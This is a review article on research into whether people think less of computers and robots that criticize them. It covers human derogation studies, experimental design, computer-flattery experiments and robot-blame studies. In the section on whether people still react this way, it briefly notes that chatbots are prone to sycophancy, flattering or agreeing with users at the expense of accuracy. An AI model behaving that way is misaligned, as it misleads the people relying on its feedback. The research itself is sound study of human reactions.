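# Whether people derogate criticizing machines as they do criticizing humans

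## What it means to derogate a critic, and how a machine can be compared with a person

Source derogation means lowering one's opinion of an evaluator because the evaluation was unfavourable. A student who gets a poor mark may conclude that the lecturer knows little, marks unfairly, bears a grudge, or is unpleasant. Psychologists usually explain this reaction as self-protection, because people can dismiss criticism if they think the critic is no good. Most of what psychologists know about it comes from experiments in which people evaluate people. But software now marks essays, screening algorithms reject job applicants, and chatbots comment on writers' drafts. Since the 1990s, experimenters have also used machines as critics. They want to know whether people derogate a criticizing machine at all and, if so, whether they do it more or less than they would with a person, or for different reasons.

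### Reactions that resemble derogation

Several other reactions to negative feedback are easy to mistake for source derogation. The most similar is rejecting the message, or discounting it, which means giving the feedback less weight in one's beliefs or actions, whatever one thinks of its source. A novelist can think an editor is excellent and still believe the editor is wrong about chapter three. Someone can also decide that a reviewer is a fool and still make every change the reviewer asked for. Discounting often accompanies derogation, but a study can't use ratings of the evaluator to measure discounting, or failure to revise an essay to measure derogation.

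People can also dislike being criticized without thinking less of the critic. Quartz's *Why are workers more resentful of criticism* describes an experiment by the economist Martin Abel with workers on MTurk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, whose managers were men or women. Criticism from a woman reduced job satisfaction by 70% more than criticism from a man, and it doubled the share of workers who didn't want to work for the firm again, but it made no difference to effort. Abel suspects that the platform explains this, because a rejected task has serious consequences for a worker there, who can't risk slackening after a warning. Job satisfaction and willingness to return are both opinions about the job. A worker who wants to leave may still think the manager competent, so such results are only indirect evidence of source derogation.

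Self-serving attribution is taking credit for success and blaming someone or something else for failure. The blame may fall on bad luck, a noisy room, or a teammate who offered no criticism. In some research on machines, people work with a computer and then say who was to blame for a poor result. A person who blames the computer has not necessarily derogated a critic, since the computer may not have criticized anything.

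General distrust of AI can also look like derogation. Someone who thinks software shouldn't judge poetry will think so before reading its verdict, and even if the verdict is favourable. The usual sign of this distrust is a label penalty, meaning that readers rate the same text lower when they believe it comes from an AI, whatever its valence (whether the feedback or decision is favourable or unfavourable to the person who receives it). An experimenter who shows people only criticism cannot tell a label penalty from derogation.

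### How people treat human critics

Lisa Sinclair and Ziva Kunda's 2000 work on women who evaluate others is a standard reference for derogation among people. According to the doctoral dissertation *Motivated Stereotyping of Women*, which builds on it, the work suggests that students and employees rate female professors and managers who give negative feedback more harshly than male ones. The proposed explanation is that the feedback threatens the recipients' self-esteem and the stereotype of women as less competent is readily available. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Self-esteem Threat and Gender Bias*, shows the pattern among students, using data credited to a 1999 publication by the same pair. Students who performed well rated male and female instructors similarly, while students with a lower grade rated the women as less competent than the men.

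A study of machines needs to look for the pattern in that result, where two kinds of evaluator get equal ratings when the news is good and unequal ratings when it is bad. Real grades are weak evidence of cause, though, because they are not assigned at random, and students who do badly may differ from the rest in their attitudes to women or to instructors generally.

*Reactions to a Black Professional* (Sinclair and Kunda, 1999) gets around part of this problem with an experiment in which a Black evaluator praised or criticized participants. Those he criticized applied the stereotype of Black people to him and rated him as relatively incompetent. When he was a doctor, criticism also led participants to suppress the stereotype of doctors, which would have favored him, while praise brought it to mind. A critic belongs to several categories at once, and on this account recipients pick the one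 that suits them. Observers with no stake in the evaluation showed none of these effects, and Sinclair and Kunda take this as evidence that the effects are driven by self-protection.

It is less certain how widely the finding about women applies. The dissertation tested it with psychotherapists. Its 176 undergraduates played the part of clients and read feedback from a male or female therapist, shown in a photograph. The feedback was positive, bluntly negative, or negative but kind. Two of the five hypotheses received partial support. The dissertation suggests that women may escape this kind of derogation in certain professions where they are the majority. However, a role-play with about thirty people in each of six groups could easily miss a modest effect, so the result is a reason for caution about generalizing the finding, but only weak evidence against it.

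People also think less of someone who delivers bad news without having evaluated anything. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on innocent bearers of bad news. In the first, which Warren (2019) describes in *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality*, a research assistant drew a number from a hat, and whether it was odd or even decided whether the participant won an extra $2. The chance of winning was 50%, according to Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*. The assistant handed the number to a colleague, whose only role was to read it out. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than participants who won did.

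In one follow-up experiment, participants imagined a hospital visit where one nurse gave them the result of a skin biopsy and another scheduled their next appointment. Bad news lowered the likeability of only the nurse who delivered it. In another, participants imagined an airline employee announcing a three-hour delay, and they liked the employee less if another plane had taken their flight's departure slot than if flights were still leaving in order. John and colleagues argue that people want to make sense of unwelcome chance events, and do so by finding somebody who meant them to happen. One experiment supports this fairly directly. Participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main *Wall Street Journal* headline would have an odd or an even number of words. Warren reports that when a research assistant told participants they had guessed wrong, they liked her less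 and thought she had hoped they would fail. The dislike shrank when participants knew that the messenger meant them well. Everyday Psych gives the example of an assistant who would earn money if the participant won, and notes that an apology or a show of sympathy did not have the same effect.

Losing a coin toss doesn't reflect a person's abilities, so injured self-esteem is a poor explanation for these results. Some of what looks like self-defence against a critic may therefore be this more general dislike of whoever brings bad news. None of these experiments involved a machine, so they cover only the human side of the comparison.

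### The design that answers the question

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people derogate an AI critic as they do a human one. Participants each write a short essay. Regardless of the essay's quality, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant praise, criticism or a neutral remark, such as a confirmation that the essay has arrived. The experimenter also randomly assigns the feedback either a person's name or the label of an AI system, keeping the wording identical under both. Participants then rate the evaluator on a 7-point scale.

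Each element of the design excludes a different mistake. If participants were not randomly assigned to receive criticism, bad writers would receive most of it, and their ratings might reflect something about bad writers. If the wording varied, an AI might seem unlikeable because it wrote stiffly. The human comparison arm, a condition in the same experiment in which a person gives the same feedback as the machine, shows how much derogation is normal for that task and wording. The person should also give feedback through the same channel as the machine, because a person who criticizes face to face differs from a chatbot in more than being human. Few studies of machines have every element. The flattery experiments of the 1990s, for instance, compared computers with other computers. The studies of unfavourable AI decisions and of negative AI feedback come nearest to the full design.

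Two subtractions give the quantities of interest. Write R(source, valence) for the average rating of a source after feedback of a given valence. The derogation gap is how much lower an evaluator stands after unfavourable than after favourable feedback:

D(source) = R(source, favourable) − R(source, unfavourable)

The source-by-valence interaction is the difference between the machine's gap and the human's:

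I = D(AI) − D(human)

If I is positive, people lower their ratings of machines more than their ratings of humans for the same bad news, which may be called distinctive derogation; if I is negative, they lower their ratings of machines less. The table gives invented ratings for one human evaluator and three ways an AI's ratings might compare.

| Evaluator | After praise | After criticism | Gap (D) | Interaction (I) |
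|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 | |
| AI with a label penalty only | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| AI with distinctive derogation | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | +0.8 |
| AI with a smaller gap | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

The AI with a label penalty only is rated one point below the human whether it praises or criticizes, so criticism lowers its rating by the same amount as the human's. The AI with distinctive derogation matches the human when it praises, but criticism lowers its rating by 50% more than the human's. An experiment containing only criticism would barely distinguish these two cases, because the AI would be rated 3.2 or 3.4 against the human's 4.2. An experiment containing only machines would find a positive gap between praise and criticism in all three AI rows, but could not show which of them was unusual.

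A smaller gap for the AI is the easiest result to misread, because it can arise mostly from people rating the AI lower than a person for praise. In this example, the interaction is −1.0. Praise accounts for 0.8 of that, since people rate the AI 5.0 after praise and a person 5.8. Criticism accounts for only 0.2, so the interaction is little evidence that people take criticism better from machines.

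The neutral condition helps show how much of each gap comes from praise and how much from criticism. Suppose the AI with a smaller gap is rated 5.0 after praise and 4.4 after criticism. If its rating after neutral feedback is 4.5, praise raised it by 0.5 and criticism lowered it by only 0.1, so there is almost no derogation to explain. If the neutral rating is 4.9, praise raised it by only 0.1 and criticism lowered it by 0.5.

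An interaction is also harder to detect than a single gap, because it is a difference between two differences and carries the sampling error of four group averages instead of two. To detect an interaction of 0.8 as reliably as a human gap of 1.6, an experimenter needs eight times as many people in each group, assuming that ratings vary equally in all groups. With 40 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a study would miss an interaction of 0.8 more than four times in ten. "No significant difference between human and AI" is therefore weak evidence of equality unless the study was large. The limits of the rating scale can also distort the comparison. An AI rated 2.5 after praise can lose at most 1.5 points on a scale that stops at 1, so a severe label penalty may make derogation look mild.

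### A gap without injured pride

Even a well-measured gap does not prove that anyone was protecting their self-image. A reader with no vanity should sometimes think less of a critic, because a surprising verdict is evidence about the critic's reliability, just as a reading of 45 degrees in a snowstorm suggests that the thermometer is broken.

Suppose a writer is 80% sure that their essay is good. A reliable evaluator judges essays correctly 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Before reading the feedback, the writer thinks there is a 70% chance that the evaluator is reliable.

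A reliable evaluator will criticize the essay if it is good and the evaluator errs, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or if it is bad and the evaluator is right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Together that makes 0.26, and the chance of praise is the remaining 0.74. An unreliable evaluator criticizes with probability 0.50. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

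Trust after criticism = (0.7 × 0.26) / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.50) ≈ 0.55

Trust after praise = (0.7 × 0.74) / (0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.50) ≈ 0.78

The writer's trust falls from 70% to about 55% after criticism and rises to about 78% after praise. This is a derogation gap of 23 percentage points, even though feelings played no part in it.

If the writer instead starts with 90% trust, perhaps because the evaluator is a computer and the writer thinks computers are accurate, the same calculation gives about 82% trust after criticism and 93% after praise, a gap of 11 points. Higher initial trust in machines would by itself halve the gap. Strong enough distrust would also shrink it. With 10% initial trust, the figures are about 5% and 14%, because the writer already thinks the evaluator's verdicts are probably random, so neither verdict changes that belief much. A small gap for machines is therefore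 compatible with either respect or contempt for them.

Initial trust in the critic also affects how much criticism lowers the writer's opinion of the essay. With 70% initial trust, criticism lowers the writer's confidence that the essay is good from 80% to about 53%. With 90% trust, it lowers it to about 39%. The more trusting writer lowers their opinion of the critic less and their opinion of the essay more. This is one way derogation and discounting can go together without a motive for either.

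Experimenters can test this innocent explanation by asking people, before they see any feedback, how good they think their work is and how much they trust the evaluator. If the explanation is right, a writer who thinks the essay equally likely to be good or bad should trust the evaluator equally after praise and criticism, and one who is only 20% sure that it is good should trust the evaluator more after criticism. If people with a low opinion of their own work still mark down their critics, simple updating cannot be the reason. The detached observers in Sinclair and Kunda's work are not enough to rule out updating, because they have no stake in the verdict but may also lack the recipient's prior conviction that the performance was good. Even if updating does explain the gap, vanity could have produced the initial 80% confidence.

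### Two expectations about machines

The best-known prediction comes from the hypothesis that computers are social actors (CASA), which holds that people apply the social rules they use with other people to computers, even when they think this inappropriate. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass made the broader case in their 1996 book, *The Media Equation*. In one experiment they describe, people rated a computer more favourably when it asked about its own performance than when a different computer asked, much as people are kinder about someone's work when that person asks. They counted thirty-five studies that had found reactions of this sort, in technology experts as well as novices, and often to plain text on a screen. In a later review, Nass and Moon add that people apply gender stereotypes to computers and return their favours. They attribute this to mindless habit and reject the explanation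 that people mistake the machine for a human being. If CASA holds for criticism, people should show a clear derogation gap for an AI critic, and on the strictest reading the interaction should be near zero. The politeness experiment cannot establish the near-zero interaction, since it compared one computer with another. Reeves and Nass also warn that people are unaware of these reactions and will deny them when asked, which is a good reason to assign people at random to a human or a machine critic instead of asking how they would feel about each.

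The opposing expectation is that people treat a machine as an impartial tool. Reeves and Nass call this the more obvious view, and they started out closer to it. On this view, tools help people get things done, and nobody has a social relationship with one. They concede that people can treat a computer this way, but think that doing so takes effort and does not last. If people dislike the bearer of bad news partly because they suspect ill will, as John and colleagues argue, they should derogate a machine less for criticizing them than they would a person, because a tool has no ill will. The interaction should then be negative. This prediction is firmest for ratings of motives and fairness, and much weaker for competence, because an impartial tool can still be faulty. A negative interaction would not prove the tool view right, because it could also appear if people trusted the machine more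 to begin with or if its praise meant little to them. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs ratings of motives, a measure of prior trust and a neutral condition.

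## Why people like computers that flatter them

Much of what people believe about reactions to a computer's opinion comes from one small experiment, which tested praise but not criticism. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise they knew was worthless and still thought better of the computer for it.

### The 1997 experiment

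Miura and Nittono, who later re-ran the task in Japan, describe it in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The participant thought of an animal and answered the computer's yes-or-no questions about it, and then the computer guessed the animal. If the guess was right, the participant thought of another animal. If it was wrong, the participant typed in a new question to help the computer guess better in future. The computer's compliments were about these questions, which were the participant's contribution to a joint task.

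The experiment had three conditions. In the sincere praise condition, the computer complimented the participants' questions, and the experimenters said that the compliments had a basis. In the flattery condition, the computer also gave compliments, but the experimenters said that they had no basis. The remaining participants received generic feedback without praise. Fogg and Nass call the flattery "noncontingent", meaning that it didn't depend on what the participant did. Nass and Yen write more bluntly in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that the experimenters told participants the flattering computer had no evaluation algorithms at all. Participants in that condition therefore had little reason to think the compliments reflected the quality of their questions.

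Participants then rated their mood, their own performance, the interaction and the computer. The questionnaire, much of which Miura and Nittono reused, included items on whether the participant felt capable during the task and whether the computer was insightful, intelligent and useful. Flattered participants were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly than participants who received generic feedback. People who received sincere praise responded in much the same way. Nass and Yen report that participants thought the flattering computer was as smart as the accurate one.

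Liking a computer for accurate praise needs no special explanation, because praise from a competent judge is good news. In the earlier example, the writer is 80% sure that their essay is good and thinks there is a 70% chance that the evaluator is reliable, so praise should raise their confidence to about 93%. But if the evaluator praises good and bad essays equally often, praise should leave the writer's confidence at 80% and gives no reason to think more of the evaluator's judgement. The flattered participants raised their opinion of both their own work and the computer's judgement, even though the experimenters had given them a reason to discount the praise. Simple updating can't explain that if they believed the experimenters.

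The finding that flattery and sincere praise had similar effects is less secure. The experiment had 41 people in three conditions, or about 14 per group if the groups were equal. With groups that small, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Sincere praise could have been much more effective than flattery without the experiment detecting it.

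### From flattery to criticism

Even if random praise makes people like a computer, random criticism may not make them dislike it. Being told that feedback is random gives people an excuse to ignore it, but they want to use that excuse only for criticism. If people protect their self-image, they should discount random criticism much more readily than random praise, and may then have less need to derogate the critic.

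*The Man Who Lied to his Laptop* hints at this asymmetry. It describes people who received random criticism or random praise for their answers, and concludes that "while people are not suckers for calumny, they are for flattery". This conclusion is about whether people believe the feedback. A textbook chapter on Reeves and Nass's work describes an experiment on how people rate the source, in which a computer arbitrarily praised some users' problem-solving and criticized that of others. Users found the flattering machine more helpful and liked it better. But the chapter mentions no neutral condition, so the gap may be due as much to praise raising the ratings as to criticism lowering them.

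Miura and Nittono ran the animal game with a praising computer, a criticizing computer and a computer that made no comment. They told participants that the program was a poorly trained AI and that its feedback was random. The praising computer gave about five compliments for every critical remark, and the criticizing computer reversed the proportion. One of its criticisms was that the participant wasn't very good at making up questions. The table gives the average ratings from the 50 students whose data they analysed.

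| Measure | Praise | Criticism | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability of the computer (1–7) | 4.61 | 3.69 | 4.58 |
| Computer's performance (1–10) | 3.43 | 3.82 | 4.31 |
| Participant's own performance (1–10) | 4.51 | 3.46 | 4.19 |
| Calmness (3–12) | 8.59 | 7.31 | 7.25 |
| Further animals the participant offered to describe | 4.65 | 5.38 | 3.55 |

Criticism accounts for nearly all of the 0.92-point derogation gap in likeability. Flattery calmed people but raised the computer's likeability by only 0.03 points compared with no comment, while criticism lowered it by 0.89, even though people had every reason to ignore the criticism. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect from the 1997 experiment.

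However, the participants may not have entirely believed that the feedback was random. When Miura and Nittono asked how far it had reflected their performance, the average answer was 4.92 on a ten-point scale. Participants who half suspected that the criticism was real could have rated the critic lower because they treated the criticism as evidence about it. But this should mainly have affected ratings of the computer's competence. Although participants disliked the critic, competence ratings didn't differ significantly between conditions, and the critic scored slightly higher than the flatterer. Criticism also didn't make people significantly less willing to do the computer a favour afterwards by describing more animals for its database.

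The sample is a serious weakness. Miura and Nittono excluded ten of their 60 participants for extreme answers, and the published averages imply that only 13 of the remaining 50 were in the criticism condition. Their other experiment, a trivia game with 72 students, found no gap in likeability. The criticizing computer scored 4.21, and the praising and silent computers scored 4.03 each. The praise in that experiment may not have worked as flattery. Some students said they found the messages hard to believe or annoying, and Miura and Nittono suspect that students took compliments such as "well done, considering how few people get this one right" as sarcasm. The students rated the praising computer as significantly less responsible and sensible than the silent one.

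### The missing human flatterer

Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from a computer has the same general effects as flattery from a person. Their experiment included no human flatterers, so the comparison is with earlier studies of human flattery. This was standard practice. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) describes how experimenters took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. It also points out that the old and new studies differ in participants, situation and procedure. The method can therefore show that reactions to computers and to people follow a similar pattern, but not that they are equally strong. To compare their strength, an experiment needs a human comparison arm.

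Johnson and Gardner review several studies that compared reactions to computers with reactions to people, and most found the same kind of reaction to both, but weaker towards the computer. In a 1998 experiment by Morkes, Kernal and Nass, participants rated a supposed person and a supposed computer as equally humorous, likeable and cooperative, but showed more mirth and made more sociable comments with the supposed person. In 2003, Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation* found that people worked harder at the relationship with a conversation partner they believed to be human. In a 2002 study by Jettmar and Nass, participants who were confident about a task did better under monitoring if they thought a person was monitoring them, but worse if they thought a computer was.

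None of these studies compared flattery from humans and computers. The 1998 result is still a reason for caution in studying derogation, because participants' questionnaire ratings were equal but their behaviour differed. People might rate a human and a machine critic the same and still treat them differently.

### When flattery works less well

The flattery effect turned out to depend on details that the 1997 experiment didn't vary. In *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Some received only factual feedback, while others also received praise. The computer used either text with a cartoon character or synthetic speech, and appeared as male or female. Flattery improved people's impressions of the computer and their ratings of its performance, but only with the cartoon character and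 only among women. Participants also followed a male cartoon's suggestions more than a female one's, but the gender of the synthetic voice made no difference. Lee suggests that synthetic speech may suppress social responses to computers.

In this experiment, flattery had no effect when the computer delivered it by voice. This counts against the expectation that more human features bring more human treatment, since a voice is about as human a feature as a computer can have. But the synthetic speech of 2008 may have kept reminding listeners that they were dealing with a machine.

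Flattery also made Lee's participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. They discounted its advice without derogating the computer, since some people liked it more when it flattered them. The suspicion is reasonable, because a computer that keeps praising people may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. If praise can reduce a machine's credibility, criticism might increase it, and a study that measures only liking would miss this. But Miura and Nittono, who based their trivia game on Lee's, found no significant difference in how often people accepted the computer's suggestions after praise, criticism or no comment.

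Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004), in *Experience as a moderator of the media equation*, repeated Fogg and Nass's task and found that experienced computer users were easier to flatter than inexperienced ones. Most people would guess the opposite, because experienced users know that the machine is only a machine, and the Queensland researchers found this expectation in an informal survey. As Johnson and Gardner summarize the results, flattery put experienced users in a better mood and made them judge the computer's performance more favourably, and they tended to believe what it said. Inexperienced users didn't react this way. Miura and Nittono note, however, that flattery did not change how much the experienced users liked the computer.

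A later experiment by the same group makes the effect of experience less clear. In *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, Johnson and Gardner (2005) put some of 60 students in a team that included a computer. Experienced users with a computer teammate rated the quality of its information 4.6 on average, compared with 6.1 for those who worked alone and 5.8 for those in an all-human team. They also followed its recommendations less. Johnson and Gardner interpret this as a social response too, comparing it to the way groups turn on a member who lets them down. But if liking a computer that flatters and rating a computer teammate poorly both confirm that people treat computers socially, it is hard to think of a reaction that would count against the idea. The differences also appeared only after the researchers split the sample by experience, which left 28 experienced users across three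 conditions.

Chiasson (2004) tested computer praise on both children and adults, again with a guessing game, alongside tests of politeness and team spirit. Chiasson concludes that text praise isn't useful for children and that the whole effect is less useful to designers than people had thought. Chiasson considers three explanations for the findings: there was no effect, the effects were too small to reach significance, or problems in the study hid them.

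### Mindlessness or anthropomorphism

Two explanations of the flattery effect have competed since the 1990s. The first is mindlessness, which means that people respond to the computer out of habits learned from dealing with people, without first asking whether those habits make sense. The computer triggers these habits by using words, responding to what people do and filling a role that a person might fill. The second is anthropomorphism, which the CASA researchers define as sincerely believing that the computer is human or deserves human treatment.

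Johnson and Gardner find mindlessness more convincing. Most participants in these studies were educated people who used computers regularly, and they firmly denied that they would ever treat a computer socially. Mindlessness also fits the result for experienced users, since people pay less attention to a task they have done many times. Johnson and Gardner reject a third explanation, that people are responding to the programmer. Most participants said they weren't thinking of the programmer, and those in experiments by Sundar and Nass behaved differently when they believed they were dealing with a person through the computer.

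Mindlessness explains the suspicion that Lee found less well, since people who doubt a computer's feedback because it flatters them have clearly given it some thought. The warm feeling may be automatic, while the decision whether to take advice is more deliberate. This would also explain how a person can like a flatterer and ignore its suggestions. This explanation is plausible, but Lee's 2008 experiment wasn't designed to test it.

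*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010) tested two explanations, anthropomorphism and mindlessness, in two experiments. The experiments varied how human the interface looked, and compared people who differed in how rationally they tended to think and how distracted they were during the task. Flattery should work better when the computer looks more human if it works through anthropomorphism, and better on people who are distracted or less inclined to analyse if it works through mindlessness. In the first experiment, cartoon characters with human features drew more positive evaluations overall. This result alone favours neither explanation, because a character can make people like a computer more without making its flattery more effective. Anthropomorphism predicts that human features will increase the difference between the effects of flattery and generic feedback,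 but in the 2008 study that difference disappeared when the computer spoke.

The two explanations may also be more alike than the debate suggests. Anthropomorphism looks weak as an explanation largely because its critics define it as a conscious belief, but *Anthropomorphism of computers* raises the possibility that it is a mindless tendency people develop through long association with their machines. Someone could then sincerely deny that a computer has feelings and still react as if it did.

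Compliments may also put people in a good mood, which may lead them to rate everything more generously, including the computer and their own work. Fogg and Nass's participants did rate everything higher, as this would predict. But in Miura and Nittono's version, praise made people calmer without making the computer more likeable, so a better state of mind doesn't always raise the ratings.

### Do people still react this way?

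People's liking for computers that flatter them is one of several social responses to computers that researchers reported in the 1990s. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer, and found evidence of retaliation. Another reported response was politeness, with people rating a computer more kindly when it asked about its own performance. Heyselaar repeated that experiment in 2023 and found no such politeness towards desktop computers.

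Heyselaar's result weakens the general claim that people apply social rules to any machine that shows a few human cues. If people are no longer polite to computers as they were in the 1990s, perhaps because desktop computers are now so familiar, other findings from that time may no longer hold either. Flattery may still work, though, because it only requires a person to enjoy a compliment, whereas politeness requires them to act as if the computer had feelings. The absence of politeness towards desktop computers is also weak evidence about chatbots, which hold conversations and are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. As for criticism, people could easily have stopped being polite to a computer that asks for a rating and still be spiteful towards one that insults them.

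## How people rate computers and robots that criticize them

Whether people rate a machine lower for criticizing them depends partly on which traits the experimenter asks about, because criticism can make a critic seem both nastier and cleverer. *Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004) describes the standard example, a 1983 experiment in which Amabile gave 100 undergraduates a favourable and an unfavourable book review from the *New York Times*. The students thought two reviewers had written about the same book, but one person had written both reviews, about different books. They rated the negative reviewer as more intelligent, more competent and more expert in literature, but less fair, likeable, open-minded and kind.

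### Criticism of somebody else

People judge critical computers in much the same way when the criticism isn't about them. Nass, Steuer, Henriksen and Dryer showed this in *Machines, Social Attributes, and Ethopoeia* (1994), with 22 people in one experiment and 44 in another. Participants had a tutoring session with a computer and took a test. Then either the tutoring computer or what seemed to be a different one praised or criticized the tutoring. According to Bracken and colleagues, a new voice was enough to make the computer seem different, even when it came from the same machine. Participants judged the computers that criticized less friendly but smarter than those that praised. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), an earlier paper from this line of research, reports that people thought a computer was less friendly when it criticized another computer than when it criticized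 itself.

The computers in these experiments evaluated a computer's performance, not the participant's. Participants had no reputation to defend, so self-protection is a poor explanation for their low ratings of the critics' friendliness. They probably just concluded that someone who finds fault is less friendly than someone who gives praise. The intelligence ratings are still a useful baseline, because if bystanders think a critical computer is smart and the people it criticizes don't, injured pride might explain the difference.

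### Criticism of the participant

Bracken and colleagues had a computer evaluate its users. The 134 participants, students in a communication research course, read 30 trivia facts on a screen and then answered multiple-choice questions about them. The praising computer responded to correct answers with remarks such as "Wow! You are doing a fine job!" and to wrong ones with a request to try again. The criticizing computer responded to correct answers with "OK" and to wrong ones with remarks such as "No, what is wrong with you". Some participants only read the remarks, while others also heard them through headphones. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire on another computer, so that politeness towards the first one wouldn't affect their ratings.

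Participants rated the criticizing computer less nice than the praising one (2.61 versus 2.99 on a nine-point scale). The difference is only about 0.3 standard deviations, and participants didn't find even the praising computer nice. The two computers didn't differ significantly in perceived intelligence. Both the niceness and intelligence ratings depended on whether participants heard the remarks or only read them. Bracken and colleagues give two of their four groups the same label, so the table below arranges the averages to match their significance tests.

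| Rating (1–9) | Written praise | Written criticism | Spoken praise | Spoken criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niceness | 2.90 | 2.98 | 3.10 | 1.94 |
| Intelligence | 2.64 | 2.98 | 2.83 | 2.18 |

Nearly all of the derogation came from people who heard the criticism. They rated the computer 1.16 points less nice and 0.65 points less intelligent than people who heard praise did. People who only read the criticism rated the computer as nice as people who read praise did, and slightly more intelligent. Neither group rated the critical computer as both more intelligent and less nice, which is how people rated Amabile's critical reviewer.

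Bracken and colleagues suggest that the spoken criticism was too harsh, and that the voice may have seemed stilted because it came after a short pause. The stilted voice can't be the whole explanation, because the spoken praise had the same fault and was still rated the nicest. Speech seems to have made criticism more hurtful in this study, whereas synthetic speech removed the effect of flattery in Lee's 2008 experiment. This suggests that a machine's voice doesn't simply weaken people's social reactions to the machine.

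In this experiment, the computer insulted people only when they got an answer wrong, so participants in the criticism group who had good memories received little criticism, which may have made the gap smaller. The remarks, such as "what is wrong with you," were also more abusive than evaluative, so a person could reasonably decide that the computer wasn't nice without having any wounded pride.

### The compliment hidden in criticism

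Bracken and colleagues had expected criticism to raise people's opinion of their own ability. This prediction comes from a paradox that the psychologist Meyer and his colleagues found in how people interpret feedback from each other.

In one of their experiments, from 1979, teachers read about two students who had given the same answer to an arithmetic problem. One student got a neutral response, such as "Yes, 32 is the correct answer". The other was praised for a correct answer ("You have done very well; I'm pleased") or blamed for a wrong one ("What have you done! 35 is wrong"). When the problem was easy, the teachers thought the praised student was less able than the other. They also thought a student who was blamed for a failure was more able. This is because people use feedback to work out what the evaluator thinks of them. They infer that a teacher who is delighted by an easy success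 thought it took the student some effort, and so has a low opinion of the student, while a teacher who is annoyed by a failure expected better.

The paradox gives people a reason not to derogate a critic, because criticism hurts people less if it implies that the critic thinks highly of their ability. But this works only if people think the critic has opinions and expectations, and they may not think so of a computer.

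Mishra's *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect* (2006) repeated a 1986 experiment by Meyer, Mittag and Engler with computers in place of the human evaluators. The computers praised or blamed people for their results on easy or hard tasks. Participants responded to the feedback, as CASA predicts, but they took it at "face value" without considering what the computer meant by it. In a later essay, *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra adds that people preferred praise, even for success on easy tasks.

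If Mishra is right, a machine's criticism has no hidden compliment to soften it, and its praise for an easy task carries no hidden insult. Both differences would make the derogation gap wider for machines than for people, whereas the view of machines as impartial tools predicts a narrower one. But Mishra's evidence is indirect. He measured how feedback affected people's feelings and their opinion of their own ability, not their opinion of the evaluator. His comparison with human evaluators also relied on an experiment from twenty years earlier.

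Bracken and colleagues' results fit Mishra's account fairly well, since criticism from the computer didn't significantly raise people's opinion of their own ability. Bracken and colleagues still suggest that constant praise may backfire in educational software because users may feel the computer thinks they are stupid, though Mishra's participants don't seem to have worried about that.

### Robots that criticize and blame

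Experiments with robots found stronger reactions. In *When the robot criticizes you*, You, Nie and colleagues (2011) had a robot teach a physical movement to 63 people. When participants tried to reproduce it, the robot gave them a good, neutral or bad evaluation, which the experimenters had assigned at random. One of the experimenters secretly controlled the robot (the Wizard of Oz method). Participants were attracted to the robot after a good or neutral evaluation, but reacted strongly against it after a bad one. The reaction to neutral feedback suggests that criticism caused most of the difference, as it did in Miura and Nittono's animal game.

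Participants who got a bad evaluation also tended to dismiss it and blame the robot, while those who got a good one took the credit. Criticism led to dislike, dismissal and blame, but these reactions may have had different causes. The robot had taught the movement, so someone who performed it badly had some reason to blame the teaching. Because the evaluations were random, participants who performed well but got a bad one were right to dismiss it.

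In Groom, Chen and colleagues' *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (2010), participants taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot then performed badly and blamed the participant, the team or itself. Participants reacted strongly and consistently against the robot that blamed them, and liked the robot best when it blamed itself. The study did not include a robot that blamed no one, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from participants resenting a robot that blamed them and how much from their liking one that admitted its mistakes.

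That experiment also leaves unclear whether people would have minded the accusation less if it had been true. *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021) varied whether the robot's criticism was true. Sixty people, 15 in each of four groups, played a game with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Each person and Pepper took turns counting the objects in a series of pictures, supposedly competing against other teams for a gift card. The experimenters fixed the results, so the screen ranked every team sixth and showed either the participant or the robot with the better individual score. Pepper then said either "I think you are doing a bad job" or "I think I am doing a bad job", which could be true or false according to the screen.

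Participants rated the robot Pepper as much less friendly when it blamed them. The target of its blame accounted for about 26% of the variation in friendliness ratings. Participants it blamed also trusted it less as a social partner and were less willing to work with it again, but their trust in its performance didn't differ significantly. In the second round, participants judged whether a picture contained more black or white, and Pepper usually disagreed with their first answer. Those it had blamed seemed slightly less likely to switch to Pepper's answer, but this difference may have been due to chance (p = 0.068).

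Whether the blame was correct made no significant difference to ratings of friendliness or any kind of trust. This is hard to reconcile with simple updating, because false blame should then have reduced trust in the robot's performance more than true blame did. Some participants thought Pepper had sensors for counting objects or measuring colours, which may have protected its reputation for competence. However, with only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of correctness.

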